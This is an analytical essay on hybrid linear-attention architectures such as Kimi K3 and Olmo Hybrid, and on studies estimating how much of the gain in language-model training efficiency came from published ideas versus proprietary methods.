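Σₛ (qₜ · kₛ) vₛ = (Σₛ vₛkₛᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

S is a matrix called the state. At each token, the layer adds one term to S and multiplies S by the query. It never goes back to the earlier tokens, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the memory doesn't grow. According to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in K3's linear layers keeps one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million.

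The drawback is that memories start to overlap. A state for keys of two numbers can hold two values perfectly if their keys are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any third key must overlap with at least one of them. The table uses invented values to show what happens when a layer stores a third value under the key (0.6, 0.8).

| Query | Value stored under that key | Result with linear attention | Result with the delta rule |
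|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (16, 6) | (12.4, 1.2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (8, 18) | (3.2, 11.6) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (10, 10) | (16, 18) | (10, 10) |

The last column shows the delta rule, an improvement that first erases whatever the state holds under the new key. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, also fades old content. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use this version:

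Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, the key has length 1, and the network computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, for each token. A small α makes the layer forget quickly. When β is one half, the layer erases the old content under the key exactly, as in the table. When β is larger, the old content changes sign, which lets the layer track something that alternates, such as whether a switch is on. Transformers struggle with this kind of state tracking because it needs many sequential steps.

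State-space models, the family that includes Mamba, came from a different line of research but work in a similar way:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the input, h is the state and y is the output. In Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced, the matrices depend on the current token, so the model can keep an important name in its state and let filler words fade.

All these designs are recurrent networks, like the LSTM that the transformer replaced. The LSTM's main weakness is that it has to process a text in order, because its gates depend on the previous hidden state. In the newer designs, each update is linear in the state and otherwise depends only on the input, so a GPU can compute the combined effect of many updates in parallel during training.

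They still can't store an unlimited text in a fixed number of entries. Merrill and colleagues note that even the newer recurrent networks have trouble copying passages and recalling details. The gain in speed appears only on texts of about 8,000 tokens or more, according to earlier work that *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so its developers had little to gain from switching.

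### Hybrids

Most large models with linear recurrent layers are hybrids that also keep some attention layers. The recurrent layers maintain a running state efficiently, and the attention layers look up exact details. In common arrangements, a few of the layers use either full attention or windowed attention.

At a context of 32,000 tokens, one layer with ordinary multi-head attention needs 512 MiB of memory in the configuration that Merrill and colleagues used. A layer with grouped-query attention needs 128 MiB, and a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB.

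In April 2026, the same team put the largest recent hybrids at 9 billion active parameters. Kimi K3, released in July, has 104 billion active parameters. Kimi calls its linear layers Kimi Delta Attention, and roughly every fourth layer uses full attention, according to the configuration file that SemiAnalysis cites. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The benchmark tests whether a model can develop working attacks on a web browser's JavaScript engine.

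K3 shows that a hybrid can work at this size, but it differs from its competitors in too many ways to show how much the linear layers helped. Olmo Hybrid is a much cleaner test, because Merrill and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 and kept most of the training setup the same. They replaced its windowed attention layers, which made up three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched the transformer's prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. Training speed per token was about equal, so the hybrid needed between a third and a half less compute to reach these results.

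The gains were less consistent on other tests. After pre-training, the hybrid was worse than Olmo 3 at code and general question answering, but it overtook Olmo 3 in both after the next stage of training. The later comparison is less controlled, because the team also changed the data and the batch size. The hybrid remained slightly behind on two tests, one of coding and one of mathematics, that the developers had not used while designing Olmo 3.

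Its best-known result is on long texts, where the hybrid scored 85.0 on the retrieval test RULER at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for the transformer, Olmo 3. But the team had also removed the hybrid's rotary position encoding. With the same position method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the recurrent layers alone account for 6 of the 14 points. Merrill and colleagues suspect that removing the encoding suits hybrids in particular, but they don't report removing it from Olmo 3 to check. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer was still ahead.

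A later analysis by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is consistent with this. The hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, and words that depend on following the story, such as pronouns. Its advantage almost disappeared when the next token repeated something from earlier in the text, which attention can look up.

Mixing the two kinds of layer also has theoretical support. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve some problems, related to running computer code, that neither a transformer nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), part of this proof depends on an unproven conjecture. The paper gives a different proof that doesn't, and that still holds when the model can write out a limited number of intermediate steps. But these theorems concern artificial problems, and the evidence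 for hybrids as language models is mainly experimental.

The experiments are also limited by their scale. Ho and colleagues point out that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales but lose that advantage at larger ones. An efficiency gain measured at 7 billion parameters may therefore shrink or grow in a model a hundred times the size.

### Whether a hybrid is a transformer

There is no agreed definition of a transformer, and forecasters have chosen different rules. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers move most of the information between tokens. The rule explicitly includes linear attention, so Kimi K3 would qualify. Another market, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, would count "a significant fusion of a transformer with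 other components" as a new architecture, and K3 could qualify as one.

If only softmax attention counts as a transformer, K3 is mostly something else. But a line between linear attention and Mamba is also hard to defend. If linear attention fades its old state, its update has the same form as Mamba's, since both multiply the state by something and add a term for the new token. It would be strange to call one a transformer and the other a rival because of their origins.

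K3 is probably best described as a hybrid built on the transformer's framework, since it still has feed-forward blocks, queries and keys, and regular layers of full attention. Whether it still counts as a transformer matters little for the question of secrecy, because it departs from the transformer using published methods. Merrill and colleagues trace the delta rule K3 uses to papers by Schlag and colleagues (2021) and Yang and colleagues (2025), and Moonshot has released its own code.

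### Chips, software and caution

A feedback loop that Rush described to Potts may help explain why developers took so long to use linear layers in the largest models, despite the savings. The transformer works, so engineers build support for it into hardware, which makes it more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. Rush also expected developers to be cautious, because they have to plan very large training runs years ahead and will not risk a major change.

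The software matters as much as the chips. Gwern notes that programmers can heavily optimise ordinary attention for existing hardware, as they did with FlashAttention, so that it can handle much longer texts. A new design has to compete with years of such work.

But hardware is only part of the explanation. Gwern also cites *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which found smaller gains from many proposed changes than their inventors had reported. Some rivals probably failed because they were not much better than the transformer. Developers can also overcome the hardware barrier. Olmo Hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 in early tests, and Moonshot's engineers wrote special GPU code to make K3's linear layers fast enough. codepointer reports that this code is public, so the next developer won't have to write it from scratch.

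Because of lock-in, the transformer's survival is weaker evidence that it is the best possible design. The point about secrecy still holds, because competitors shared a public base whatever their reasons for choosing it. If anything, lock-in would hurt a secret architecture more, since its owner would have to write and maintain all the supporting software alone while everyone else improved the tools for the public design.

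### The debate of May 2026

Experts, including some of the transformer's inventors, still disagree about how long it will last. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) announced a public debate in San Francisco on 5 May 2026 between two of the 2017 paper's eight authors. Łukasz Kaiser, who later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, was to defend the transformer. Llion Jones, now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, was to argue the other side alongside Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Adrian Kosowski of Pathway.

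The format was closer to a boxing match than a scientific meeting, with short rounds and a "clapometer" to pick the winner from the audience's applause. The organiser, Pathway, was not neutral, because it develops its own alternative to the transformer, called Dragon Hatchling. Its chief executive was one of the two moderators, and it names Kaiser, who defended the transformer, among its investors and advisers. The applause is therefore no evidence about which architecture is better. The line-up does show that serious researchers, including one who helped design the transformer, are now devoting their careers to a successor.

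The invitation cited a *Wall Street Journal* prediction that "post-transformers" would dominate AI in 2026. Among models with known designs, K3 is the closest to a post-transformer so far, and it still depends on full attention in about a quarter of its layers.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Rush has a bet on the same question with Jonathan Frankle, who was a Harvard professor when Rush described the bet in 2022. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027.

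Rush already expected to lose when he bet against the transformer. He made the bet because he was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a researcher in a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new. He called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing.

Forecasters on two websites have followed the question:

| Website | Date of forecast | Chance that transformers still lead |
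|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 90% |
| Metaculus | October–November 2025 | 98% |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% |

The Metaculus question had only 13 forecasters at first and just 19 by the time its forecast reached 98%. The Manifold market had 129 traders. All these forecasts came before Kimi K3.

The gap between the two websites may come from the word "Transformer-like", which the proposition does not define. One trader on Manifold asked about hybrids such as Jamba. Another reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, and Rush apparently said they count as long as the experts are transformers, which leaves the question of hybrids unresolved. If K3 counts, Frankle's position looks very strong, because he would win with either a conventional transformer or the most prominent alternative to it.

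As of October 2026, the wager has less than three months to run. Rush's pessimism about his own side still looks justified, since no model known to have abandoned attention is near the frontier. But the companies behind the leading models on most benchmarks do not publish their architectures. Unless those companies disclose more, Frankle and Rush will have to settle the bet without being able to inspect how those models are designed.

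## How much of the gain in training efficiency came from published ideas

Outsiders cannot inspect the closed models of 2026, but they can measure how much less compute a developer now needs to reach a given level of performance, then ask which ideas produced the saving and whether they were public. Ho and colleagues used the historical record of language models to estimate the total saving. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to trace it to particular ideas, and the two that they found saved the most compute both came from published papers.

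### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old training method needs C floating-point operations (FLOP) to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. For example, if C = 10²⁰ and f(C) = 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of C because the gain can change with the size of the training run. One idea might save half the compute in every model, while another saves almost nothing in a small model and 90% in a large one. The second idea's gain is scale-dependent. Most earlier studies assumed that gains were the same at every scale.

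### The historical estimate

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models but could use only about 231, because they needed each model's size, publication date, amount of training data and test results. They measured performance by the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

They started from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

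L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. To capture better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N · e^(a·t), D_eff = D · e^(b·t)

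Here t is the time in years. A newer model performs as if it had more parameters and data than it has, and the rates a and b measure how quickly this advantage grows. The team's fitted constants imply that a is about 0.06 per year and b about 0.90. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, 0.96 per year, and doubles every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The team's median estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

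Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. (Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues count from 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew.) The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did.

Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000-fold figure too literally. Their data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, since both let a developer reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

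### How much the transformer contributed

The same study estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That would be about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress.

Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from the transformer at 7.2-fold, but the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives Ho and colleagues' estimate for the switch from LSTMs to transformers as 60-fold. The larger number may come from a passage in which Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found a 61-fold saving when they compared a transformer with a 2014 recurrent model on English-to-French translation.

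The 7.2 figure also depends on a restrictive assumption in Ho and colleagues' model, that the transformer lowers the loss by one fixed percentage, estimated at 4.6%. If the transformer's real advantage grows with compute, the formula would probably attribute much of that growth to the passing of time, because developers used more compute each year. Experiments are needed to separate the effect of compute on the transformer's advantage from the effect of time.

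### Changing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern part with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation after each step → before each step | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent → AdamW optimiser | 1.67 |
| Sine-and-cosine positions → rotary positions | 1.44 |
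| GeLU → SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm → RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules → cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

None of these changes even doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their separate results suggest. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the "retro" one, which has the older parts and learning-rate schedule, but the measured advantage was 1.33 times. (It was 2.7 times when the team compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves.) The separate gains from an LSTM to the modern transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

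The team attributes this to the parts of a design being suited to each other. A modern car with a Model T engine would perform worse than the original Model T, so an engineer who swapped the engines to measure the modern engine's contribution would overestimate it. Adding up the gains that papers report for their own methods is even less reliable. Gundlach and colleagues found that these gains are usually larger than the ones measured in later comparisons.

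A 7.9-fold gain is still nowhere near 22,000. The team therefore tested whether the gains are larger in larger models.

### A transformer advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
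LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. The transformer's exponent is larger in size, so its loss falls faster as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute shows that the transformer's gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the gain.

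In the experiments in the paper's first version, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, but 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The retro transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the improvements made since 2017 lowered the loss curve a little but hardly changed its slope, at least at these sizes.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

The other large scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the training tokens.

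In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that puts most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow roughly equally. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules, which lead to very different models with a budget of 10²² FLOP:

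| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion | 2.23 |
| Chinchilla | 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 2.14 |

The losses look similar, but each further reduction takes a lot of compute. A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule could reach a loss of 2.23 with about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain at this budget is about 3.4-fold. The exact ratio of tokens to parameters matters less than avoiding an extreme one. A simpler version of the rule, 20 tokens per parameter, would give 9.1 billion parameters and 183 billion tokens, with almost the same predicted loss.

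Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to experiments on models that were too small, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), and a fixed-length warm-up period. The error wasted compute because developers trained large models roughly as Kaplan's rule recommended. GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and Google's PaLM had 1.44. Ho and colleagues calculated that the Chinchilla rule would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM.

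### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The current version of their paper multiplies three gains:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM → transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation → Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
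| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit using their logarithms, which sum to the logarithm of the total gain. The first two changes make up 2.55 + 0.57 = 3.12 of the total 3.53, or 88%. "Everything else" is mostly mixture of experts, along with the small improvements the team tested itself. The team estimated the gain from mixture of experts at about 2-fold, based on other researchers' papers.

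The first version, from November 2025, gave a total gain of 6,930-fold for 2023. Scale-dependent changes contributed 2,700-fold, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The revision halved the total but barely changed that share.

This is strong evidence that the largest known improvements were public. DeepMind, which Google owns, published the Chinchilla rule in 2022, five years after the transformer paper. Some developers may have known about the better allocation earlier, but after that anyone could use it. OpenAI had also published the earlier, mistaken rule, so open publication spread an error that wasted computing power.

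Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain, about 6.5 times the 3,360-fold gain that has been identified. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is 19% of the estimated gain. If secret methods accounted for the whole gap, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule would still account for about 72% of the estimated gain on that scale. Both totals used in this calculation are very uncertain.

### Methods that neither study could count

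Gundlach and colleagues reviewed only ideas they could read about, so their list of the largest gains could not have included a secret one. A large secret gain would show up in the gap between their total and the historical estimate only if the historical data include the models that used it.

Ho and colleagues could use a model only if its size and training data were known, which excludes the models whose developers disclose least. If a company found a method in 2022 that halved its training costs and never released details of the resulting models, neither the 3,360 nor the 22,000 would include it. Secret methods at the leading companies may therefore have contributed more than the 6.5-fold gap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compares developers directly, puts shared improvements at 7.5-fold and finds a "meaningful proprietary component".

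Both studies also end in 2023, before reasoning models, and count only arithmetic operations. They therefore leave out the gains from FlashAttention, which makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. They also leave out the gains from most of the engineering that keeps thousands of GPUs busy, where much of a developer's private skill may lie.

### A long way from the experiments to 2023

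The 352-fold gain is an extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the paper extends its curves as far as 10²³, as Anson Ho, the historical study's first author, points out in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). A small error in the slope would therefore produce a large error in the estimated gain.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% in either direction. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485-fold, which would leave a gap of about 45-fold, to 35,860-fold, which would leave none. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so that conclusion is much firmer than the 3,360-fold estimate.

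The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Switching off dropout alone reduced the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and other untried settings might also help. However, the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, which could have understated the transformer's advantage, since it may be larger on longer texts.

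The difference in slopes has some independent support. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech. But Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in slope between several designs, one of which combined a transformer with an LSTM.

The calculation also uses a 2023 compute level well below the frontier. The paper's trend line for notable models reaches about 10²² FLOP in that year, while Ho and colleagues put the frontier models of early 2024 at around 10²⁵. If the curves continued that far, the two public ideas would give the developers of the largest models an even larger efficiency gain.

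### Whitfill's correction

The formula behind the 22,000 figure assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the result is biased if a developer's choice of how much data to use depends on how good its methods are.

The formula underestimates progress if developers with better methods also train on more data, because it attributes gains from the methods to the data. If better methods let a developer outperform others with less data, it overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The formula gave 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

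To find the direction of the actual bias, Whitfill compared estimates of β, the exponent that describes how much extra data helps. Experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got 0.04 from the historical data. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so their estimate of that rate could be about nine times too high.

This correction would shrink the total gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold, because the rate is in an exponent. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10, a ninth of that is 1.1, and e^1.1 is about 3. A 3-fold gain seems too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain in very small models, without counting mixture of experts or the Chinchilla rule.

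Whitfill calls the nine-fold figure a first-pass estimate and says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already given one such reason, which is that about 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where a steep curve and a shallow one fit the data almost equally well. In the Epoch AI post, Ho nevertheless calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The criticism weakens any argument that starts from the 22,000 figure, including the claim that there is a 6.5-fold gap that secrets could explain.

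### Better data

If the gap is real, better training data could explain it without any secret algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets. They cite Li and colleagues (2024), who claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own dataset but found that most of the common web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three.

*Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026), a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a direct test. The experimenters chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (pages that a trained classifier selected as useful). The newest dataset gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe gave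 a 3.7-fold gain, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Multiplied together, the gains would give 44-fold, but the joint gain was again smaller, at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The post describes data and model improvements as mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up, but that doesn't mean their savings in compute multiply.

A 12-fold gain from data would more than account for a 6.5-fold gap, though the two studies measured performance differently. The 12-fold gain came entirely from public datasets, so outsiders have found large improvements in data without company secrets. But the leading companies' data is private and could be better. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. If he is right, most of that progress came from data,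 which companies disclose less than any other input.

The experiment was too small to settle this for frontier models. The experimenters suspect that careful selection of training text helps small models most, because they have little room for useless text, while strict filtering could leave a large model with too little to train on. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure.

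### Estimates of the annual rate

Published rates of improvement in training efficiency vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues give 2- to 6-fold.

| Source | What it covers | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, up to 2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
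| Gundlach and colleagues, current version | Identified public ideas, 2012–2023 | about 2.1-fold |
| *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* | Public recipes and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Personal best guess, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

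The benchmark estimate shows why the ranges are so wide. Ho, Denain and colleagues put models on a single scale of capability and measured the effect of extra compute within each of Meta's LLaMA families, where the training recipe stays the same. Multiplying compute by e raised capability by 0.168 points on average. At fixed compute, frontier models improved by 0.297 points a year, which implies a yearly efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold. But the LLaMA 3.1 models alone give 0.12 points rather than 0.168, and a yearly gain of around 20-fold. The researchers do not know why that family differs.

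Ho's guess of 10-fold a year is higher than the other estimates partly because it includes post-training, which they mostly don't cover. He doubts that changes in architecture could explain such a rate. At that rate, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be a million-fold, yet the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both contribute, but is not sure they are enough to explain the rate.

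The lower rates come from controlled experiments or identified ideas, and the higher ones from statistical comparisons of finished models. Secret methods could explain some of the difference, but so could post-training, better data, or developers tuning their models to do well on benchmarks. The current estimates are too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations.

### The same idea is worth more to a larger developer

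Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2-fold relative to an ordinary transformer. Their advantage over the LSTM grows as compute increases, even without new inventions.

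*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two simple formulas. In the usual one, capability is A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The other is an extreme case in which algorithms help only as far as compute allows:

Capability = min(A, T) · T

If T is 10 and A rises from 100 to 1,000, the first formula gives ten times the capability. The second gives 100 both before and after, so the better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. That claim is too strong for an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, but their small-scale results do suggest that the formula is wrong.

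A published method can be available to everyone and still favour the developers with the most chips, because its benefit can grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together improved training efficiency about 1,300-fold at 10²² FLOP, while the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved it 7.9-fold in their smallest comparisons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the first version of their results to isolate the gains that do not depend on scale. Those gains come to about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 9% a year.

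## How much developers differ when compute is equal

The estimates of training efficiency so far compare methods from different years, so they don't show whether some companies know more than others. Testing that requires comparing developers that used the same amount of compute at about the same time. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT attempted this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found large differences in efficiency between developers, but concluded that the best models score well mainly because of compute.

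### The regression

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives zero. With ten options per question, guessing gets about 10%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of 75.9% for DeepSeek's model, which becomes (75.9 − 10) / 90 = 73.2% after rescaling.

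Most of the scores come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on thousands of open-weight models until March 2025. The team added closed models and some large open ones from other lists. It estimated training compute with the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens, and then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the rescaled score and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about −1 for 27%. Test scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and taking the log-odds makes that curve roughly a straight line. The slope β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.

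The other terms divide up what compute does not explain. The period effect δ captures progress that all developers share. It takes one value for each of three periods, and the first, from October 2022 to September 2023, is the baseline. The developer effect ν is the average advantage of one company's models after accounting for compute and date. Ten large developers each have their own value, and the team sorted the rest into small, medium and large groups, with the small group as the baseline. The model effect ε is what remains for each model.

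The fitted slope is 0.789 and the constant β₀ is −21.10. For a small developer with 10²⁴ FLOP in the first period, the equation gives −21.10 + 0.789 × 24 = −2.16, which corresponds to a score of about 10%. The other predictions in the table come from the same coefficients.

| Developer | Period | Training compute | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | October 2022 – September 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10% |
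| Small developer | July 2024 – March 2025 | 10²⁴ | 19% |
| Small developer | July 2024 – March 2025 | 10²⁵ | 34% |
| DeepSeek | July 2024 – March 2025 | 10²⁴ | 23% |
| Microsoft | July 2024 – March 2025 | 10²⁴ | 48% |

### Turning effects into compute

Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the team converted each effect into a compute factor M, the multiple of compute that would raise the score by the same amount:

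β · log₁₀(M · C) = β · log₁₀(C) + δ, so M = 10^(δ/β)

The effect of the last period is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so a developer in the first period needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to reach the same score. The middle period has an effect of 0.702, which gives a factor of 7.8. All the estimated shared progress had therefore happened by mid-2024, although the estimates are imprecise enough to allow for some progress afterwards.

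The same formula works for developers:

| Developer | Effect (ν) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
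| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The factors compare each company with small developers, so a Microsoft model did as well, on average, as a small developer's model with 60 times the compute. Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek is about 26-fold.

We can learn very little from this ranking about the companies most often suspected of having secrets, because the standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the estimated effects. If the slope is right, the 95% confidence interval for OpenAI's efficiency runs from one fifth to about 550 times that of a small developer, so the data are consistent with OpenAI having no advantage or an enormous one.

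The small standard errors for Nvidia and Microsoft are probably underestimates. The team calculated them by treating each developer's models as one group. When a regression gives a company its own term, that company's model effects must average zero, so this method captures little of the uncertainty from having only a few models.

Mertens and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores each term explains. Compute and developer overlap, because some companies consistently train bigger models, so the answer depends on which the researcher considers first. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developer alone 25%, and both together 50%. Compute gets 40 points if it comes first and the remaining 25 if it comes second. A Shapley decomposition averages the two, giving compute 32.5 points and developer 17.5.

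In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on whether the sample includes all the models, only those from large developers, or only the bigger or smaller half of those. Shared progress explains 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% is unexplained and is counted as model effects.

### How much the best models owe to compute

To examine the frontier, the team compared the highest-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%), with that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). The team calculated that compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

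These percentages depend on a hidden choice of how much compute to count as zero, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published shares fit a baseline near 10¹⁸ FLOP. A baseline of 10²¹ FLOP would change them to 62% and 84%. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the researchers' own group, states that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, which is more precise than the method allows.

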